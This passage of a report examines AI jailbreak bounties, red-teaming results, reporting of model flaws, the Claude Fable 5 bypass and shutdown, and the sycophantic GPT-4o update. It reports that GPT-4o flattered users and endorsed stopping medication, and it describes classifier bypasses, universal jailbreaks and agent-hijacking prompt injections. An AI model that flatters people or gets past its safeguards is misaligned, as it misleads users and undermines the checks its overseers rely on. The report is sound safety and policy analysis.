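They also got much faster feedback. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas bounty participants had to submit a report and usually had only one retry. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could only check an answer by following its instructions. The grader made mistakes, such as refusing to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, but Anthropic estimated that running it again would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 per cent of all submissions.

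Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. These differences made the demo easier than a real attack, but a real attacker could take longer than a week. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it could have truthfully said that hundreds of people had tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak.

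### The newer classifiers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the universal jailbreak of 2025 to a "bug bounty program", although the jailbreak came from the public demo. The post introduces a replacement system that refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests and adds about 1 per cent to computing costs, so Anthropic can afford to use it.

The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four systems that participants attacked under similar rules. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions, and the researchers called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

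| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system, which also checks the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

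Participants estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each. The only universal jailbreak of the system in the second row took 100 hours.

The bounty in the third row of the table found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find some for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who had seen only the bounty's result would have thought the system safer than it was.

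Testers found no universal jailbreaks in the final system, but they made about a third as many attempts. If that system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a 32 per cent chance of finding none. The fall in high-risk jailbreaks is slightly better evidence of improvement, because at the oldest system's rate there was about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

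Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't. Anthropic also changed the questions and the reward structure partway through the series. The new classifiers are probably stronger than the old ones, but the bounty alone doesn't establish this.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5 after releasing the model. Applications opened in August 2025 and testing began on 16 September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

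OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but reduced the number of questions to five. Applications opened on 23 April 2026, the day the model's system card appeared, and NeuronFeed (2026) gives 28 April as the start of testing, so the card couldn't include any of the bounty's findings. A company that mentions a bounty like this at launch is describing tests it plans to run.

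The rules covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the app for OpenAI's coding agent. A jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT would not have counted, even though ChatGPT has far more users. Participants had to start with a clean chat and use one prompt for all five questions, which probably ruled out attacks that build up over a long conversation.

They also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation system, so a prompt that got all five answers but set off an alert would have failed. This rule is reasonable if an alert leads the company to stop the user in time, but an attacker who already has the answers may not mind losing an account.

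In July, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It accepted reports on GPT-5.5 until 27 July and planned to pay only for reports on GPT-5.6 after that. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won, so outsiders can't tell whether it raised the reward because the first offer had attracted too little effort or because a jailbreak had alarmed it. Participants can't clear this up because their non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

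### The Safety Bug Bounty and rare failures

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to bypass the company's account controls. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500.

General jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people who find them to its occasional private bounties. A jailbreak that only makes the model swear or give information anyone could find with a search engine earns nothing. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, a condition that reflects the objection from 2023. For example, bad medical advice given to someone who asked in good faith harms users, but retraining a model to give better advice is hardly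 a specific fix.

The bounty covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent to leak data or do something harmful, but only if they work at least half the time. An attack that works once in ten tries doesn't qualify, although an attacker who sent it to a million people could hijack about 100,000 agents. The attacker could also send seven versions to one person. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 52 per cent.

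Many of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's inbox competition failed when researchers repeated them, so a rule like this could exclude much of what skilled people find. Under such a rule, someone who discovers a hijack that works 5 per cent of the time can spend days trying to make it more reliable or move on to something that pays. If they move on, OpenAI may never hear about the hijack.

OpenAI has good reason to want reliable reports, because someone has to reproduce each failure and later check that the fix worked. If a hijack worked half the time before the fix, five failed attempts afterwards are good evidence that the fix worked, since an unfixed hijack would fail five times in a row only 3 per cent of the time. For a hijack that works once in 1,000 tries, the same confidence takes more than 3,000 failed attempts. Unreliable reports can also overwhelm a bounty. The open-source project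 curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of them, some written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

A threshold also needs a stated number of tries, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. In ten tries, a hijack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A fairer test would combine the success rate with the number of people an attacker could reach and the harm to each.

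### Security flaws are a separate matter

OpenAI's largest rewards are for security flaws. It raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the maximum rose to $172,000 with bonuses in November 2026.

The new maximum illustrates what an exceptional finding could earn with every bonus, and nobody had received it when OpenAI announced it. The ordinary limit for a critical flaw is $30,000 before bonuses. In OpenAI's other example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over someone's ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, Clubic reports. A researcher who supplies a reproducible demonstration can get 15 per cent extra.

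An account takeover like that comes from a flaw in the ordinary software around the model, and it would be just as serious if the model never gave a harmful answer. Engineers can usually find the cause, fix it and confirm that the attack no longer works. The two kinds of problem overlap in agents, where a prompt injection can expose as much private data as a break-in, and OpenAI moves reports between its safety and security bounties when they are submitted to the wrong one. But the number of security researchers a company has paid, or the total it has paid them, is not evidence that anyone has tested how its models behave.

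### What it means when nobody wins

If nobody wins a bounty, the hours spent searching put a lower limit on the work needed to find a jailbreak. The rule of three applies to hours of searching as well as to conversations. If the chance of finding a universal jailbreak is the same in every hour, a failed search implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that finding one takes on average at least a third of the hours spent.

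The limit for Anthropic's first bounty, based on 4,720 hours, is about 1,600 hours, or about 1,100 if the low end of the time estimate is right. For the final version of the newer classifiers, which participants attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours, the limit is about 580 hours. Five people working full time would need about three weeks to put in 580 hours, which is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but not for a well-funded group.

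The limit applies only to people like those who took part. An hour of testing by a newcomer counts for less than an hour by an expert, and the experts who broke Anthropic's intermediate system also had automated tools. Vetted volunteers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may not be representative of a criminal group or a government.

The size of the prize also affects what a bounty finds. Someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would break even on a $25,000 reward after 250 hours if they were certain to win, and after 50 hours if they had a one-in-five chance. A jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours to find could remain undiscovered because looking for it doesn't pay. Many people do this work out of curiosity and will spend longer than the money justifies, but an attacker who wants a weapon doesn't decide how long to search based on what those hours could earn.

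The limit also applies only to the version tested, a prototype that refused 44 per cent of requests. The figure of 1,600 hours is therefore little evidence about the more permissive system that Anthropic opened to the public on the day it announced the result. Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI's biology bounties, because the company's announcements don't give the hours spent, the number of participants or the results.

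## How a reported failure is checked, ranked and fixed

A failure stays in the model until the developer learns of it and acts. Someone has to reproduce the failure, write it up, check whether it is new, judge how serious it is, change the system and retest it. Reports get lost at every step, and developers publish very little about how many are lost.

### From noticing a failure to reporting it

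Many failures are never reported because nobody recognises them in time. *To Err is AI* cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the model, and the lawyers apparently believed its answers, so they had no reason to report them.

People who recognise a failure often don't know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to had never heard of the existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

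Some companies have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. This is his own account. Both men also have an interest in the matter, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and both want developers to pay outsiders for reports. Still, someone who gets no answer may well give up, or post the jailbreak where criminals can copy it.

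A report may lack the details needed to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through the company's website, an API or another firm's product) and where the person was, because laws differ by location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Longer forms probably get better reports, but from fewer people.

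Collecting evidence of some failures is risky. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, the tester may break the law by keeping the picture or sending it to the developer. Few of the 12 systems had any guidance on this.

Companies can also update a model without telling its users. If a developer tries the reported prompt a week later and gets a refusal, an update may have fixed the failure, or the model may just have answered differently this time. A reviewer who tries the prompt only once could close a valid report.

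### What counts as proof

The 2024 DEF CON challenge set a higher standard of proof than most. In it, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, while a second model, WildGuard, screened its conversations. Participants had to find a "flaw", which the organisers defined as a significant violation of the model card, the document that describes what a model is meant to do and how well it does it.

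The card included a claim that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A single bad answer doesn't contradict this, because a model that refused exactly 95 per cent would still have a 64 per cent chance of giving at least one bad answer to 20 such questions. Ten bad answers to 100 questions would be good evidence against the claim, because the same model would give 10 or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

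Even 100 questions are too few to catch a modest shortfall reliably. If the true refusal rate were 90 per cent, only about 55 per cent of tests that size would produce 10 or more bad answers. With 300 questions and a similar standard of proof, more than 90 per cent of tests would catch the shortfall. The organisers therefore asked for hundreds of samples for the larger prizes.

A low refusal rate for one group can also be due to chance. Colin Shea-Blymyer, the CSET researcher who won the prize for the best single submission, wondered whether a 90 per cent refusal rate for questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about each of 20 groups, and the model has a 95 per cent chance of refusing each question, whatever the group. The chance that at least one group will have a refusal rate of 90 per cent or lower is about 44 per cent. A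 tester who finds such a group should check the result with new questions before reporting it.

The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could cherry-pick by reporting the failures and leaving out the refusals.

### What the participants and organisers learned

Shea-Blymyer began by looking for a jailbreak and won a small bounty for one. On the second day, a conversation with an organiser convinced him to attack the claims on the model card instead. The card didn't say whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, so he asked it to summarise laws that didn't exist, and it invented their contents. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more.

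The organisers then warned on the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified person. According to *To Err is AI*, the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants hadn't seen. His report therefore revealed a gap in the documentation as well as a weakness in the model.

Most participants kept trying to get past the safeguards. Many submitted a single bad answer as proof of a failure, so the organisers introduced two bounties: $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and at the end of the first day the organisers stopped paying the lower bounty for jailbreaks.

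One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his first single examples, and again when they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, but he kept going and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of the $7,400 the organisers paid out. The remaining $5,050 could have covered at most ten more $500 bounties, so at most 12 of the 200 reports earned one. The organisers believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers still recognise single examples in some way, but with limits to keep the rules from becoming too permissive.

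The reports also exposed a mistake in the event's set-up. WildGuard was running with a more permissive setting than the judges had expected, which made OLMo easier to jailbreak. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded more because of how the organisers had connected the two models than because of either model. A developer who tries to repeat a failure on the model alone could miss a fault like this.

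The judges needed expertise as well as time, so they consulted legal experts and looked up whether particular chemicals were dangerous. From the second day, they accepted reports only in English because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. A failure that occurred only in Korean could no longer earn a bounty.

*To Err is AI* contrasts two kinds of model card. One rules out uses that prove unsafe, as OLMo's did with legal advice, and the other lists approved uses and treats all others as unintended. The organisers think combining the two is probably best. A list of approved uses would give testers a clearer target than OLMo's card, which covered all common uses. It would also let a company dismiss a report about a use it knew was common but had never approved.

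### Too many reports

The DEF CON judges compared each report to a small scientific paper that needed peer review. To get through 200 reports in a weekend, they began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They sent most reports back after the quick checks, usually because the report showed one example of a known weakness. CSET (2024) reported that the judges worked non-stop and read every submission themselves.

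Duplicates take up time too, even when people submit them honestly. The organisers thought a public list of accepted reports would have spared the judges some of this work. Developers that keep jailbreaks secret can't publish such a list, so their testers can't know what others have already found. Merging reports is also risky, because if a reviewer treats two different failures as one, the developer may fix the first and never look at the second.

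AI tools make the problem worse because they can write a convincing report of a failure that doesn't exist. Writing one by hand takes effort, which discourages people who have little to show. Suppose a company receives 200 reports, of which 10 describe real failures, and each first check takes 15 minutes. Checking them all takes 50 hours. If AI tools increase the number of reports to 2,000 without finding anything new, checking them takes 500 hours, and reviewers take much longer to reach the 10 real failures.

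There are no good public figures for how close developers are to that position. HackerOne, which sells bug bounty services, counts only valid reports in its figures for autonomous agents and prompt injection, so its figures leave out the invalid reports that waste reviewers' time. The clearest warning still comes from the open-source project curl, which closed its bounty after receiving a large number of poor reports.

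The DEF CON organisers recommend filtering people by their record, as Bugcrowd, the bounty platform they used, does for its commercial clients. Filtering would reduce the workload, but it would also keep out newcomers, on whom bug bounties depend for new finds. A strict filter might have excluded the security engineer, whose early reports the judges rejected.

Asking for logged test runs may work better, because a program can replay the prompts before a person reads anything. An AI agent could also produce those logs, but who wrote the report matters little if the failure recurs when the developer replays the prompts.

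### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

Developers usually decide for themselves how serious a report is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often use unpublished criteria and have a reason to rate jailbreaks as minor, because serious ones embarrass them. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to its reports but dispute their severity.

In July 2026, following a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

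| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Answers at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack | The model does most of the work and the user needs little skill with AI |
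| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | The technique is already public or very easy to find |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. Every security scanner can detect Log4Shell today, so the jailbreak gives an attacker no capability gain. A capability gain of zero ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is ranked CJS-0. The same behaviour would have ranked higher in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw.

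Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense because it stops developers from spending weeks on one that only reveals what anyone can look up. But it also makes one company's severity ratings depend on its competitors' products. If a rival released a model that finds difficult flaws for anyone who asks, the same jailbreak of Claude would be rated less severe, even though Claude hadn't changed and attackers in general were better equipped.

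A jailbreak's rating can also change after the developer receives the report. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted tester keeps it secret, but gets the full score if someone publishes it. A developer that postpones a fix because of a low rating is relying on the tester to stay silent and on nobody else finding the technique.

Other scales give different results. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and gives 40 per cent of the weight to how many developers and models they affect. A jailbreak that works on only one of five developers' models can't score more than 8, however dangerous the answers are. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure how many developers are affected.

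In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed another system, which also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). If the big developers adopt a common scale and publish their ratings, outsiders could at least compare them.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 alongside its scale. Participants aren't paid, but anyone can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell other affected developers what they find, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This is much more open than the company's biology bounty. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results from the HackerOne programme.

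### Fixing and testing again

Developers use "fix" for anything from adding a sentence to a document to retraining the model. At DEF CON, the immediate result of the legal-advice report was the warning on OLMo's model card. The organisers expected the warning to make responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, since most people who chat with a model never read its card. The organisers left the jailbreaks to be fixed in later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

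A developer can often respond faster by making its classifiers stricter, but this also blocks some legitimate requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 because they resemble dangerous ones, and it can widen or narrow this "safety margin". Widening it after every report would stop more attacks but gradually make the model useless to people who defend computer systems.

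Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks partly because fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both may be right about different failures. Anthropic's scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that will take a long time to fix, which suggests that Anthropic expects some. But a slow fix is a poor reason to refuse a report, because the developer could watch for the attack in the meantime.

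Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also fear lawsuits. A written record that a developer knew about a danger could help someone who later sues the developer for negligence, which gives companies an incentive to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that a company has ignored a report for this reason.

After a fix, the developer should retest the model with many rewordings of the original prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer, so a model that now refuses the reported wording may still answer a paraphrase. The retest should also include harmless requests on the same subject, to check whether the fix blocks them. The person who reported the failure can rarely check any of this. FAR.AI found that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and didn't guarantee they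 would act on a finding.

### Sharing reports and protecting testers

Even a complete fix protects only one developer's users. Many attacks that worked on one model in Gray Swan's competitions also worked on others, so a report sent to one developer can leave several others exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, but how much they use it isn't public.

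*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal by 34 authors. The group wants a standard report form, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a coordination centre that would notify every affected developer and keep a public record of known failures and their fixes (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025). The group argues that employees and approved contractors can't anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of users will do, and that outsiders won't fill the gap if reporting is difficult or dangerous.

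Software security already works roughly this way. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws since 1988, passed them to the affected companies and helped arrange publication after a fix. Testers usually wait a few months before publishing. Jailbreaks fit this arrangement less well, because nobody can be sure that a fix covers every variation, and publishing the method could help people find one that still works. That is a good reason to keep the prompts secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took.

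Testers need legal protection because their work can look like an attack. Asking a model for weapons advice breaks most companies' terms of use, whatever the motive. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that developers discouraged research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed failures. But developers can't promise immunity to everyone who claims to be a researcher, since a criminal would claim the same.

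In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and protect testers from legal action. It builds on HackerOne's earlier promise for security research, which excludes people who act in bad faith, such as extortionists. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. HackerOne benefits commercially if more companies invite testers, and the promise covers only people who test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

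FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form released in July 2026, has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. Its designers took advice from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and had security researchers try early versions by reporting real failures they had found. However, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the form at its release as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that gathering reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unfixed failures, so the system doesn't store reports by default.

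## What testing before release caught and what it missed

Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before the company released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later Anthropic took the model offline, after researchers at Amazon got past those safeguards and the US government intervened. Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and an update to ChatGPT in 2025 also went wrong within days of reaching the public. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's own tests led it to cancel the release of a model.

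### Claude Fable 5 before launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because of its hacking skills. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The case for releasing Fable to everyone therefore depended on how hard the classifiers were to bypass.

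Anthropic based most of its tests on a set of realistic hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its older models could usually complete these tasks, so a failed attack on Fable would reflect strong safeguards and not a lack of skill. Several outside groups then tried to get past the safeguards:

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
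|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, launch version | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
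| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | A jailbreak that exploited a flaw in Firefox, several on simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
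| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch version | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The launch post says that participants in a bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but not that they were attacking Opus 4.8 rather than the new model. The two models' safeguards were similar but not identical, because one component had to be trained separately for each model.

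The bounty on Fable itself was much smaller, with 2,000 submissions, and produced no successes. That result is almost worthless as evidence, because the public bounty produced only two successes in about 100,000 attempts. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce no success 96 per cent of the time. Even if each submission represented four attempts, the chance of no success would be about 85 per cent.

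Bounty participants also worked under restrictions that real attackers could avoid. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them. The rule of three implies that finding a universal jailbreak under these restrictions takes at least about 330 hours on average. Anthropic lists the restrictions among its reasons for caution.

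Anthropic's later claim of "thousands of hours" of testing covers much more than the bounty. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* attributes those hours to the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams combined. The system card accounts for about 1,000 hours of bounty work and a few days each from most of the other outside testers. Unless those outside teams were large, Anthropic's staff probably did a good part of the total.

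The UK institute's result was the most worrying. Its red-teamers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic had expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and by that standard they were doing about as well as it had hoped. The institute warned against reading much into how long it had taken, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

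### The Amazon report

The first public claim of a jailbreak came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hobbyist jailbreaker, who announced soon after the launch that they had obtained useful information from Fable on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the others contained only general information that was already public. The bounty programme 0DIN later claimed, in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, that it had 11 jailbreaks of the model before the one that made headlines. 0DIN earns money from such findings, and neither its claim nor Pliny's has been confirmed.

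*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first companies to receive the earlier Mythos model. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day.

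At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon had been testing on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

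On the Friday, officials wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. One official told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call, with no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

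### A security threat or a borderline request

Officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards is more serious than the same gap in a weaker model's because it exposes more dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report as an isolated problem when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

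Anthropic called the bypass narrow. After the shutdown, it tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named could write such code too, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

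Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need from an AI model, and that the government's response seemed out of line with what the report contained.

Anthropic's account of what Amazon obtained is better supported than the government's, because Anthropic names the models that could do the same, while the government's reasons come mostly from unnamed officials. But the fact that other models matched Fable's answers in one report doesn't establish the most that a determined attacker could have got with the same technique. Anthropic also made the comparison itself, while its best model was off the market.

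Anthropic's description of the problem changed as well. On 12 June it described a few minor flaws that were already known, and didn't mention any code to exploit them. Company officials were telling the government that the bypass didn't reveal a fault in Fable's safety systems. By 30 June, Anthropic described the bypass as a borderline case, because the safeguards were meant to block the behaviour as a precaution even though it was unlikely to do harm. Since the company meant to block the behaviour, the bypass was a failure, though probably a small one.

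The bypass may have been only part of the reason for the controls. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had been alarmed to learn that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to act on Amazon's finding. If they had trusted each other more, that finding might have led to a weekend of work on the classifiers instead of a shutdown.

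Before launch, the testers had warned of the same general kind of failure as the bypass, though no published result shows that anyone had found Amazon's particular technique. The UK institute had obtained answers about finding and exploiting software flaws, and ALICE had noticed that the classifiers treated borderline requests inconsistently. Anthropic published both findings on the day it released the model. It had decided that it could tolerate this kind of failure, and doubling the number of testers wouldn't have settled whether the government could tolerate it too.

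Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. If that assessment applied to the old safeguards too, the department had shut down a model whose safeguards its own testers considered extremely strong.

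The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company also began work on the shared severity scale for jailbreaks. If the scale had existed in June, it might have given the two sides a firmer basis for their argument.

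The finding that took Fable offline came from professionals at a partner company, not from members of a crowd. It had that effect partly because of their skill, but also because their chief executive was already on the phone to the White House. A hobbyist with the same finding would have had to report it through a form.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, ordinary users exposed a very different failure. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Users posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), and three days later a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

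The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to like agreement, so a model trained to earn their approval can learn to agree too much. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared prompts. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

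OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite a few experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

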